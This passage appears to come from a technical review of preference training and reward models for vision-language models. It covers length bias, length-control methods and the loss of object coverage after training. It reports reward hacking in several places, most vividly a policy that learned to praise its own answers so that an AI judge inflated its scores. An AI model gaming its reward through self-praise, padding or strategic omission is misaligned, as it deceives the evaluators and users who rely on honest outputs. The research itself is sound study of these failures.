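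Wadhawan and colleagues used their VaPR pairs for DPO and didn't train a separate reward model. When they trained on POVID, the implicit reward soon ranked every training pair correctly, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking through style and length. With VaPR, its accuracy improved gradually. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 64.8 to 76.2 after training on VaPR and to 70.1 after training on POVID. On NaturalBench, an adversarial test with paired images and questions, its score rose from 12.7 to 14.5 with VaPR and to 13.1 with POVID. VaPR's average gains over ten benchmarks were 6.5% for LLaVA models but only 1.5% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The two datasets also differ in their questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of editing. The team also didn't test whether a text-only model could still predict the VaPR labels.

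### Adding text-only preferences

Another line of work adds preference pairs without images, because they are plentiful and cheap. *RoVRM*, by Wang, Gan and colleagues, trains a reward model first on 20,000 text-only pairs, then on 10,000 pairs in which a caption replaces the image, and finally on pairs with real images. For the first two phases, it selects pairs whose effect on the reward model's parameters resembles that of the pairs in the next phase.

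RoVRM is a reward model trained in two text phases before it is trained on image pairs. Best-of-8 selection with RoVRM reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER captions that contained a hallucination from 37.1% to 23.9%, while a reward model trained only on image pairs reduced it to 29.0%. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 66.7 to 82.0 with RoVRM and to 73.6 with the other reward model. Without the text-only phase, RoVRM's score fell to 71.3. After both text phases, training on 5,000 image pairs worked about as well as training on 83,000 without those phases.

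These gains in selection are real, but they don't show whether the reward model became better at checking answers against images or at judging text. The captions chosen with RoVRM also named more of the objects present (53.2% against 50.3% without selection), so RoVRM wasn't just picking the most cautious captions. A version trained on no image pairs did worse, especially in reinforcement learning, so the image pairs contributed something. But a reward model that had become better at judging plausible text would score yellow bananas higher than the green ones in the kitchen photograph. Wang, Gan and colleagues didn't test RoVRM with the images removed, which would have shown how much it depends on them.

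Other developers have adopted the approach without settling the question. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added text-only pairs in a second training stage, and *BaseReward* (2025) also found them useful for multimodal reward models. *MSRL* (2026) presents reinforcement learning on text as a way to keep improving such models without more image data. If the text-only pairs teach general standards, such as answering the user's question, they may even reduce the influence of a single image dataset's quirks. One way to check this, based on the reweighting experiments, is to test the reward models on the pairs that a text-only model gets wrong.

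### Benchmark scores in 2026

VL-RewardBench contains 1,247 pairs that test general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 released pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and coding. The first two rows show general models prompted to act as judges.

| Model | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
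| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Proxy-GRM | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 |

The Proxy-GRM scores come from *Rationale Matters* (2026) and the others from Zhang and colleagues. Small differences between papers mean little. *Rationale Matters* reports 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench for a competing model, R1-Reward, while Zhang and colleagues measured 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation always placed the chosen answer first, and that the model often got stuck repeating itself, so no verdict could be extracted.

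### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures whether the reward model scores the better answer higher, but not by how much, and the size of that difference affects reinforcement learning. The benchmark pairs also come from other models and may include few of the answers that a policy will find during training.

Optimization can make a rare reward error common. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a needless apology, and the reward model gives these answers 3 points too many. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies their odds by $e^{3/0.5}$, or about 400, so apologies appear in roughly 80% of its answers. Yet the error would barely lower the reward model's score on a benchmark with few apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in a text-only model, where the policy exploited a reward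 for apologies until training collapsed. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) found that a visual reward model's overall score hid poor performance on the cases that optimization made more common.

Best-of-n selection is closer to actual use than the benchmarks are, and its results don't always match theirs. Earlier work found a correlation above 0.9 between prompted judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and their success in selecting answers to exam questions. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation for their scoring layers. Two layers trained on different parts of the same data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. When the team retrained a layer on the policy's own outputs, labeled by automatic checks, the captions it picked had a CHAIRs score 5.1 points lower than the policy's default captions. Yet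 its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of layers trained on altered captions. The team used CHAIR both to label the outputs and to measure the result, so the captions may not be more accurate in other respects.

A reward model can also help one policy and harm another on the same benchmark. In best-of-4 tests by Zhang and colleagues, Skywork-VL Reward raised InternVL2.5-8B's MM-Vet score from 51.2 to 54.6 but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 57.8 to 54.9. Qwen's LLaVA-Bench score, however, rose from 87.3 to 90.5.

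A reward model that helps select better responses may not improve a model when used for training. Using RoVRM to pick the best of eight captions raised the share of objects in AMBER images that LLaVA-1.5-7B named from 50.3% to 53.2%. When Wang, Gan and colleagues used RoVRM to train the same model with reinforcement learning, the share fell to 48.2%.

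## Longer answers and the control of length

Length is probably the easiest of a reward model's text cues for a policy to exploit, because the policy can always add another sentence without using more information from the image. Developers can penalize length or try to keep it out of the reward. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from text-only models, where some corrections have made the reward favor answers that are too short.

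### How length comes to pay

Raters often favor the longer of two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that raters find complex answers hard to check and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. A vote for the longer answer doesn't show whether the extra length made it better, though sometimes it does. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that open-ended requests for an explanation call for more text than specific factual questions do.

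The reward model therefore also learns to reward length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on preferences between text-only answers. It correctly ranked 80.7% of test pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 56.9% of those in which it was shorter. With a different base model, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

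Preference optimization can then amplify the bias toward longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used human votes on text-only answers, in which an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy gives the longer one 88% of the time. In the paper's experiments, DPO raised the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 310 to 378 in one with 8 billion.

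PPO has the same tendency. In text-only experiments by Bu and colleagues, answers grew from 198 to 261 tokens. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, in which PPO with length as the only reward did about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. Sun and colleagues suspected the same loop in LLaVA-RLHF, though they published no answer lengths. In preliminary tests, however, Bu and colleagues saw no such growth with some models and datasets.

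### Why extra sentences cost more with images

Each sentence a model adds to an image description can introduce an error, and later sentences are less reliable. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, examined 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 and found that 4.1% of object mentions were hallucinated in the first sentence, 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onward. If every sentence mentions the same number of objects, extending a caption from three sentences to five raises its expected share of hallucinated mentions from 6.9% to 11.3%.

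*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already described this pattern and suggested that early errors lead to later ones. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) found it in 16,000 hand-annotated captions, so it isn't an artifact of automatic object matching.

Models may hallucinate more in longer answers because they have used up what they can recognize while the context still calls for a complete description, rather than because of length itself. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. In one test, they cropped photographs to about a third of their area. In another, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the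 answer. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) reports that later parts of a caption describe smaller objects.

Under either explanation, a reward for length does harm by training the policy to keep writing after it has described what it can see clearly. The extra text may not make the description more complete, since longer captions don't reliably name more of the objects in the image. None of these studies compared captions before and after preference training, so they indicate the likely harm from longer answers but don't measure how much of it the reward causes.

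### Vision-language models choosing between long and short options

Vision-language models can also favor length when they choose between answers they did not write. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested this with 5,976 questions about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. Each question has four options describing what the photograph might show. GPT-4o rewrote the options so that all four were long, all four were short, or only the correct one differed in length. The table gives accuracy on the bird questions when the options describe the bird without naming the species; guessing would score 25%.

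| Model | All options long | Correct option shorter | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blurred photographs | 35.7 | 11.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Qwen relied more on length when blurring hid the image details. Its accuracy fell in all three conditions, but least when the correct option was the longer one. The gap between the last two columns grew from 66.8 to 72 points, and an accuracy of 11.7% is far below chance.

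Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a longer option lists more features to check against the photograph. A fairer comparison keeps the correct option short and lengthens only the wrong ones. In that comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 45.2% on birds. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy stayed at 54.5% on birds but fell from 69.2% to 57.5% on dogs. Both models are therefore biased toward longer options, though Sonnet 4.5 is less biased than the table suggests. Both are older models, and the study didn't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

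Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tried two ways to correct the bias without retraining the model, but neither distinguishes long wrong options from long correct ones. Dividing each option's log-probability by its length raised Qwen's accuracy from 26.6% to 41.9% when the correct option was shorter, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.8% when the correct option was longer. A rule that favored the model's early layers, where the bias is weaker, reached 45.5% when the correct option was shorter, but only 24.7% when it was longer.

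The same bias may affect vision-language models used as judges, since a judge also chooses between answers of different lengths. If so, the judge will favor longer answers most when it can't make out the detail that separates the two, and those are the pairs where correct labels matter most for training a reward model. This is an inference from the study, because picking one of four descriptions isn't quite the same task as judging free-form answers. Developers could test it by adding uninformative sentences to the worse answer in a pair and blurring the image, then counting how often the verdict changes.

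### Padded reasoning and self-praise

Models that reason in writing before they answer have more room for padding. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, policies rewarded for careful reasoning may produce repetitive thoughts and pointless rounds of self-correction. Reward models that score reasoning step by step can encourage this, because they give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. The survey also describes multimodal models that restate the premises or insert empty sentences to make their reasoning resemble a rigorous deduction. Asked the time in the kitchen photograph, such a policy might write that it will examine the clock carefully, repeat that there is a clock on the wall, and double-check its answer without mentioning the position of the hands.

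Added text can also influence the judge directly. *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model that compares two answers in writing before scoring both. During GRPO, this model compared each of the policy's answers with the others in its group, and the answer's average score became its reward. In a test of reward hacking, the researchers trained both the reward model and the policy for five passes through the data, instead of the two used in the main experiments.

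The resulting policy began to praise its own answers. When asked to name a famous sight in a photograph, it gave a detailed answer identifying Diamond Head in Hawaii, then added that the answer met "the highest standards of accuracy and completeness". GPT-4o, the judge for two LLaVA-Bench tests, tended to repeat this praise in its verdicts and gave the policy very high scores. When the researchers removed the praise by hand and had the answers judged again, the scores fell below those of a policy trained for the normal time. The extra training had therefore made the answers worse, despite the high original scores.

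Zhou and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the overtrained reward model had become worse at reading text in images and so relied more on what the policy wrote. They present self-praise as a case study of deliberate overtraining and don't say how common it would be in an ordinary run. Still, the case shows why a benchmark score from one AI judge is weak evidence when another AI judge supplied the reward, because the same added text can inflate both scores.

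### Forms of length control

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward:

$$r'(I,x,y) = r_\phi(I,x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ the penalty for each one. LLaVA-RLHF used a version of this penalty.

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.01 per token. Answer A has 60 tokens and a quality of 0.8. Answer B is padded to 140 tokens and has a quality of 0.3. Answer C has 10 tokens and a quality of 0.2.

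| Penalty per token | A (60 tokens) | B (140 tokens) | C (10 tokens) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| 0.03 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 0.0 | C |

Answer A scores highest for any penalty between about 0.004 and 0.022, so the penalty doesn't have to match the bias exactly. But with a penalty of 0.03, training would push the policy toward answers like C, the worst of the three.

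Real reward models don't add a constant amount per token. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of a text-only reward model and found that they rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off or fell slightly. If the bonus in the example stopped growing at 100 tokens, a penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 0.4 points too much from every 140-token answer. Their method trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with the fitted curve. When they used each reward model to label pairs for DPO, the resulting policies' answers averaged 174 tokens with this method, 227 with a constant penalty and 254 with no correction. The policy trained with their method also had the highest win rate after an adjustment for length.

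DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract a penalty, but the penalty can go into its derivation. If the policy is meant to maximize $r - \alpha|y|$, the same steps that lead to the DPO loss give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $u$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, as in ordinary DPO, and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. This is length-regularized DPO, or R-DPO. The added term attributes part of the vote to length. At the start of training $u$ is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a difference of 100 tokens, the weight falls to 0.38 if the longer answer won and rises to 0.62 if the shorter one did. The policy thus learns more from votes that length can't explain.

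BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, replaces the length term with $\theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$, where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that counts as long and 0 otherwise. The strength of the bias, $\theta$, is learned during training. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't determine how much of the preference for length is bias. If all the judges overrate long answers by one point, the votes look the same as if long answers really were one point better. Someone therefore has to decide how long answers should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps the policy's answer lengths close to the reference model's.

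ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates length from quality inside the reward model. Two small output layers, or heads, read the same network. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the votes, while further terms in the loss push the two scores apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODIN}} = \mathcal{L}(r_Q + r_L) + \eta_1\big(|\rho(r_Q, |y|)| - \rho(r_L, |y|)\big) + \eta_2\,\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

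The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, so the second term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is strongly correlated with it. The last term keeps the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, from overlapping, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the strength of these constraints. The policy then trains on $r_Q$ alone. Because some questions need longer answers, Bu and colleagues add a third head that uses the question to set how much of the length score to add back.

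The experiments on R-DPO, BA-DPO, ODIN, the fitted curve and the third head all used text-only models. Of the methods described here, only the per-token penalty has been tested in preference training with images, and LLaVA-RLHF tested it only together with two other changes to the reward.

### When the correction goes too far

Newer text-only reward models can penalize length so heavily that they mark down correct answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

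An older reward model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes preferred the concise wrong answer to the padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have created the opposite bias. To correct for length bias, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the model's internal representations of padded and concise answers and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in both directions without lowering accuracy on the unpadded answers.

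The evidence against ODIN is more mixed. In tests by Bu and colleagues, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy in predicting votes fell from 62.2% to 57.9%, which they call over-correction. Zhao and colleagues argue that a reward model that stops using length as a shortcut should be expected to lose some accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won, and in their tests ODIN's overall accuracy hardly changed. The trained policies don't show much harm either. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 31%, with answers about a fifth shorter. A reward model trained on pairs balanced for length is a clearer case of over-correction. Its policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before PPO, and it won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

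Ferrara and colleagues looked for over-correction in the implicit reward of DPO. They measured how often it agreed with human votes on pairs that differed in length, then subtracted its agreement rate on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the policy still uses length to predict votes. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which wrote 289 tokens on average before preference training.

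| Method | Average tokens | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 |

R-DPO removed more of the added length than BA-DPO, but its gap became negative. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to favor shorter answers even where people preferred the longer one. R-DPO's gap was nearly the same with the 8-billion-parameter model, at −0.038. The reversal is small, and the developers of BA-DPO ran the comparison. They had also weakened R-DPO's penalty from its published value of 0.02. At that value, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, and the share containing Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%. Raters in this dataset favored formatting about as strongly as length, so the policy seems to have replaced length with formatting, another superficial feature.

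For image descriptions, a more precise correction would remove unsupported sentences and keep the others, whatever their length. Han and colleagues do this after generation, without preference training. They compare each sentence's probability given the image with its probability given a blank input, and cut the caption off at the first sentence whose probability the image doesn't raise enough. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%. Agreement with human captions, as measured by SPICE, rose slightly from 21.4 to 22.2, but fell to 21.3 with a much stricter threshold. The human captions are short, so a caption can score well on SPICE and still leave out much of the picture.

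## Descriptions that name fewer objects after preference training

Cutting a caption short removes correct details along with errors. Preference training can also make captions cover less, even when they stay about the same length. This loss doesn't show up in hallucination rates, which count only the objects a caption names. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much of the improvement after preference training the original model could match by stopping earlier.

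### How omission lowers the error rate

Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. One caption names eight of them and two objects that aren't there. Another names six of them and no absent objects. The error rate falls from 20% for the first caption to zero for the second, but recall falls from 80% to 60%. F1, which combines recall with the share of named objects that are really there, falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If four of the objects in the first caption were guesses, two right and two wrong, a model could produce the second caption by leaving them out, without getting any better at recognizing objects.

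Some methods build their preference pairs from scores that can favor captions naming fewer objects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* presents CHAIR-DPO, which samples two answers from the model, uses an object detector to list what is in the image, and marks the answer with the lower CHAIRi as chosen. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits each answer into factual claims and has an openly available vision-language model judge each one. Each rejected claim lowers the answer's score by one, and correct claims add nothing. Under either score, a caption that correctly names one object does as well as one that correctly names six.

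CHAIR-DPO was trained at several values of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker penalty lowered both hallucination and coverage on AMBER. The model started with a CHAIRi of 7.6% and a Cover of 51.7%, and training with $\beta = 0.5$ lowered these to 3.8% and 48.7%. With $\beta = 0.2$, CHAIRi fell another 0.8 points to 3.0%, and Cover fell another 2.1 points to 46.6%. With LLaVA-MORE-8B, which uses a newer language model, Cover fell from 53.2% to between 49.4% and 50.7%, with no steady trend across the values of $\beta$.

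### Four public checkpoints

Lee studied four checkpoints (released sets of trained weights), all trained from the base model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two are RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO. The third, CSR, comes from *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024). In CSR, the model scores its own answers, and the method corrects those scores with a measure of each answer's relevance to the image. The fourth, HA-DPO, comes from *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023). It trains on pairs of answers in a consistent style, in which only the rejected answer hallucinates, and adds an ordinary language-modeling loss to keep training stable.

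All five models described 500 COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail" and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In the table, F1 and the two category columns count each type of object once per caption, while CHAIRi counts every mention.

| Model | CHAIRi (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Categories per caption | Absent categories (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
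| Base model | 14.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 26.4 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 11.4 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 2.8 | 21.5 | 84 |

Every checkpoint hallucinated less than the base model but also had lower recall, between 65.1% and 76.2% compared with 80.5%. None had a significantly higher F1. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.0. On a second set of 500 photographs, its gain was 0.5 points, and CSR's F1 was significantly lower than the base model's, by 2.0 points.

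These four checkpoints can't show how common the effect is, because Lee left out a fifth, POVID, for not lowering recall. POVID's recall was 81.4%, but it brought little improvement. Its CHAIRi was 13.7%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%.

New training runs on the same base model also reduced coverage, though by less. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained four versions with DPO or a variant that accounts for the severity of errors. The share of AMBER captions with a hallucination fell from 35.9% to 25.1–26.9%, while Cover fell from 51.7% to 49.6–50.4%. For two of the versions, AI judges first checked that each chosen answer kept the essential correct content. This didn't clearly protect coverage, perhaps because the judges accepted most pairs unchanged. The researchers ran each version once and give no margins of error,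 so the small differences between versions mean little.

### Stopping the base model early

Before Lee's study, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) had already argued in *Less is More* that models hallucinate because they stop too late, and that very detailed training captions teach them to continue past what they can see. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token wherever the training caption continues, so they left that token out of the probability calculation at those positions. This training used no preference pairs. It shortened LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by about a quarter and lowered CHAIRi from 15.4% to 11.3% and recall from 77.1% to 74.3%.

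They also found that the image affects when the model stops writing. Adding noise to a photograph made the model more likely to end its description, and placing a second photograph beside the first made it less likely. The model seems to compare the text it has written with the contents of the image.

Lee uses the stopping decision as a control, without training the base model further. At every step, the method adds a constant $b$, called a bias, to the end-of-sequence token's score. Under greedy decoding, the caption then ends at the first step $t$ where

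$$\ell_t(\text{EOS}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{v \neq \text{EOS}} \ell_t(v)$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the log-probability of token $v$ in the unmodified model, and EOS is the end-of-sequence token. Suppose the log-probabilities of EOS and the best other token are −4.0 and −0.1 after the second sentence, and −2.5 and −0.2 after the third. A bias of 2.5 ends the caption after the third sentence, and a bias of 4 ends it after the second, provided that no earlier step meets the condition. The bias doesn't change which words the model picks before the caption ends, so one caption generated without the bias is enough to work out where any positive bias would end it.

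Lee chose the bias on half of the photographs, so that the base model's recall matched the preference-trained model's, and compared their hallucination rates on the other half. The result is a stopping share, the part of the improvement that early stopping reproduces:

$$s = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{stopped}}}{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{trained}}}$$

$H$ is the hallucination rate of the base model, the base model stopped early, or the preference-trained model. For RLAIF-V, these rates are 14.39%, about 7.64% and 3.39%, respectively. Early stopping therefore accounts for about 6.75 points of the 11.00-point reduction, or 61%.

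| Checkpoint | First COCO set (%) | Second COCO set (%) | AMBER (%) | First COCO set, matched for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61 | 58 | 20 | 0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77 | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| CSR | 86 | 74 | 103 | 22 |

For these three checkpoints, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the CHAIRi improvement on the COCO photographs. On AMBER, stopping the base model early worked about as well as CSR. HA-DPO improved CHAIRi by only 2.3 points, too little to calculate a meaningful share reproduced by early stopping.

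The last column matches the base model to the checkpoint by word count instead of by the number of objects named. Early stopping then reproduces at most 22% of the improvement, because the preference-trained captions are nearly as long as the original ones or longer. Comparing captions of equal length is a sensible check for padding, but it would miss most of the effect of naming fewer objects.

The control shows that a model can achieve much of the drop in CHAIRi without learning to see better. It doesn't show that preference training taught the models to stop early. To match the recall of CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the base model had to stop after fewer than 50 words on average, while these checkpoints wrote more than 75. Other simple strategies might reproduce more of the drop. When Lee asked the base model for a brief description, it hallucinated less on AMBER than with early stopping at the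 same coverage. Taking the best of several such strategies hardly changed the COCO shares but raised RLAIF-V's share on AMBER from 20% to 31%.

### Why the captions stay long

The missing objects are mostly ones the base model mentions late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 3% to 7% of the correct categories from the first third of the base model's list, but 36% to 51% of those from the last third. Hallucinations are also more common late in a caption, so leaving out late objects removes many errors too.

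CHAIR-DPO and CSR often repeated objects they had already named instead of introducing new ones. Between the 20th and the 100th token, they mentioned objects 85% to 99% as often as the base model, but introduced only 39% to 68% as many new categories. RLAIF-V mentioned fewer objects in the later part of its captions, so more of that text was about something else.

Lee then forced the checkpoints to write longer captions by subtracting up to 10 from the end-of-sequence token's score. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words on average, but only 38 of the 989 added object mentions named a new category. CHAIR-DPO recovered 9% of its lost recall, CSR 4% and RLAIF-V 2%. HA-DPO, which had lost much less recall, recovered 58% of its loss. One RLAIF-V caption gained a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, although it had already mentioned the people and the cake. The test is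 weaker for RLAIF-V because its captions grew by only about five words.

The scores used in training may explain why descriptions name fewer objects. Yu and colleagues filtered RLAIF-V's pairs until the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word. This removed a reason to write shorter answers, but the score still gave no credit for naming another object. Opinions didn't affect the score, because the step that splits answers into claims extracts only facts. Mentioning a half-hidden chair can therefore lower the score, but describing the cheerful mood of a scene can't.

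With CHAIR-DPO, repetition can improve the score directly, because CHAIRi counts every mention. A caption that names four objects in the image and one that isn't there has a CHAIRi of 20%. If it mentions each correct object twice, its CHAIRi falls to 11%, though it contains the same error and no new information. Lee didn't compare models trained under different scores, and the base model also repeats itself often, so it is unproven that these incentives caused the repetition.

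One of the examples chosen to illustrate CHAIR-DPO's success also shows what the method can leave out. The base model describes a woman painting a wall in a room with a couch, a chair and two other people. The paper highlights the chair and the two people as errors, but not the couch. After training, the caption is more accurate. It omits the chair and the two people, and adds a detail the old one missed, the woman's glasses. But it also omits the couch, while mentioning twice that she is painting and remarking that she seems to enjoy it.

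### Restoring the missing objects

The base model's captions still named 47% to 48% of the object categories that the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR models missed in the same photographs. Lee used these captions to restore objects without further training. The method, base-guided restoration, finds categories that only the base model's caption names. If the base model was confident enough when it first mentioned an object, the method adds a sentence such as "There is also a chair in the image" to the preference-trained model's caption.

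Lee set the confidence threshold on the first COCO set and tested the method on the second. Recall rose to between 79.2% and 79.7%, within a point of the base model's 80.1%. But only 41% to 45% of the added categories were correct, and most of the reduction in hallucination disappeared. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of absent categories rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the base model. At equal recall, the share was still 3.1 points lower in the restored RLAIF-V captions than in base-model captions stopped early, but the restored CHAIR-DPO and CSR captions had no clear advantage.

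The low accuracy of the added objects partly justifies the preference-trained models' omissions. About 73% of the categories in the base model's captions were correct, but only 39% to 42% of those the three checkpoints left out were correct, so the checkpoints dropped more absent objects than real ones. A useful method for restoring omitted objects would have to check each one against the image again.

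### Fewer yes answers on POPE

On POPE's yes/no questions about whether an object is present, RLAIF-V answered yes less often than its base model. In the version with randomly chosen absent objects, the share of yes answers fell from 40.6% to 33.5%, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. These figures imply that RLAIF-V correctly confirmed about 66% of the objects that were present, down from 79%, and wrongly confirmed fewer than 1% of the absent ones, down from about 2%.

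To test whether this reluctance explained the change in accuracy, Lee shifted the base model's preference between yes and no until it answered yes as often as each checkpoint. Its accuracy then matched the checkpoint's to within 0.8 points for all four checkpoints on all three versions of POPE, and the shifted model and the checkpoint gave the same answer to 94–99% of the questions. Most of the difference on POPE therefore comes from a change in how readily the model says yes, and there is little sign that it recognizes objects better or worse. LLaVA-RLHF had also answered yes less often without becoming more accurate.

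On POPE, CHAIR-DPO and CSR answered yes almost as often as the base model, even though their captions had lost more recall than RLAIF-V's. On the random version, CSR answered yes 40.4% of the time, and its accuracy was unchanged at 88.4%. This suggests that the model can still recognize many objects when asked about them but mentions fewer of them on its own. A POPE score therefore can't show whether a model's descriptions have become less complete.

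### Improvement that remains at equal recall

RLAIF-V did more than leave objects out. At equal recall, its CHAIRi was 4.3 points below the base model's on the first COCO set and 5.0 points below on the second. CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 and 4.6 points below, and CSR's was 1.3 and 2.5 points below, though CSR's result on the first set could be due to chance. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost 1.8 points of coverage, early stopping explained only a fifth of its improvement. Lee reports that a concurrent study by Lingkai Bu and Qian Gao, which cut base captions to equal recall, also found RLAIF-V's improvement on COCO the hardest to reproduce by simple means.

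A further test suggests that RLAIF-V's improvement depends on the image. Lee measured the probability that each checkpoint assigned to each object word in the base model's captions. Compared with the base model, RLAIF-V made hallucinated objects about 1,000 times less probable and correct ones about 15 times less probable, a ratio of about 67. With an unrelated photograph, the ratio fell to about 2. The other three checkpoints favored correct objects much less strongly, and no more with the right photograph than with an unrelated one. They may mainly have learned which object words are likely to be wrong in general.

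Human judgments also support RLAIF-V. In tests by Yu and colleagues, people found hallucinations in 67.1% of the base model's answers and 44.5% of RLAIF-V's. In a separate automatic comparison with GPT-4V, based on both helpfulness and accuracy, the share of wins rose from 16.2% to 22.5%. Neither test measured coverage, but the second result is some evidence that the answers hadn't become less useful overall.

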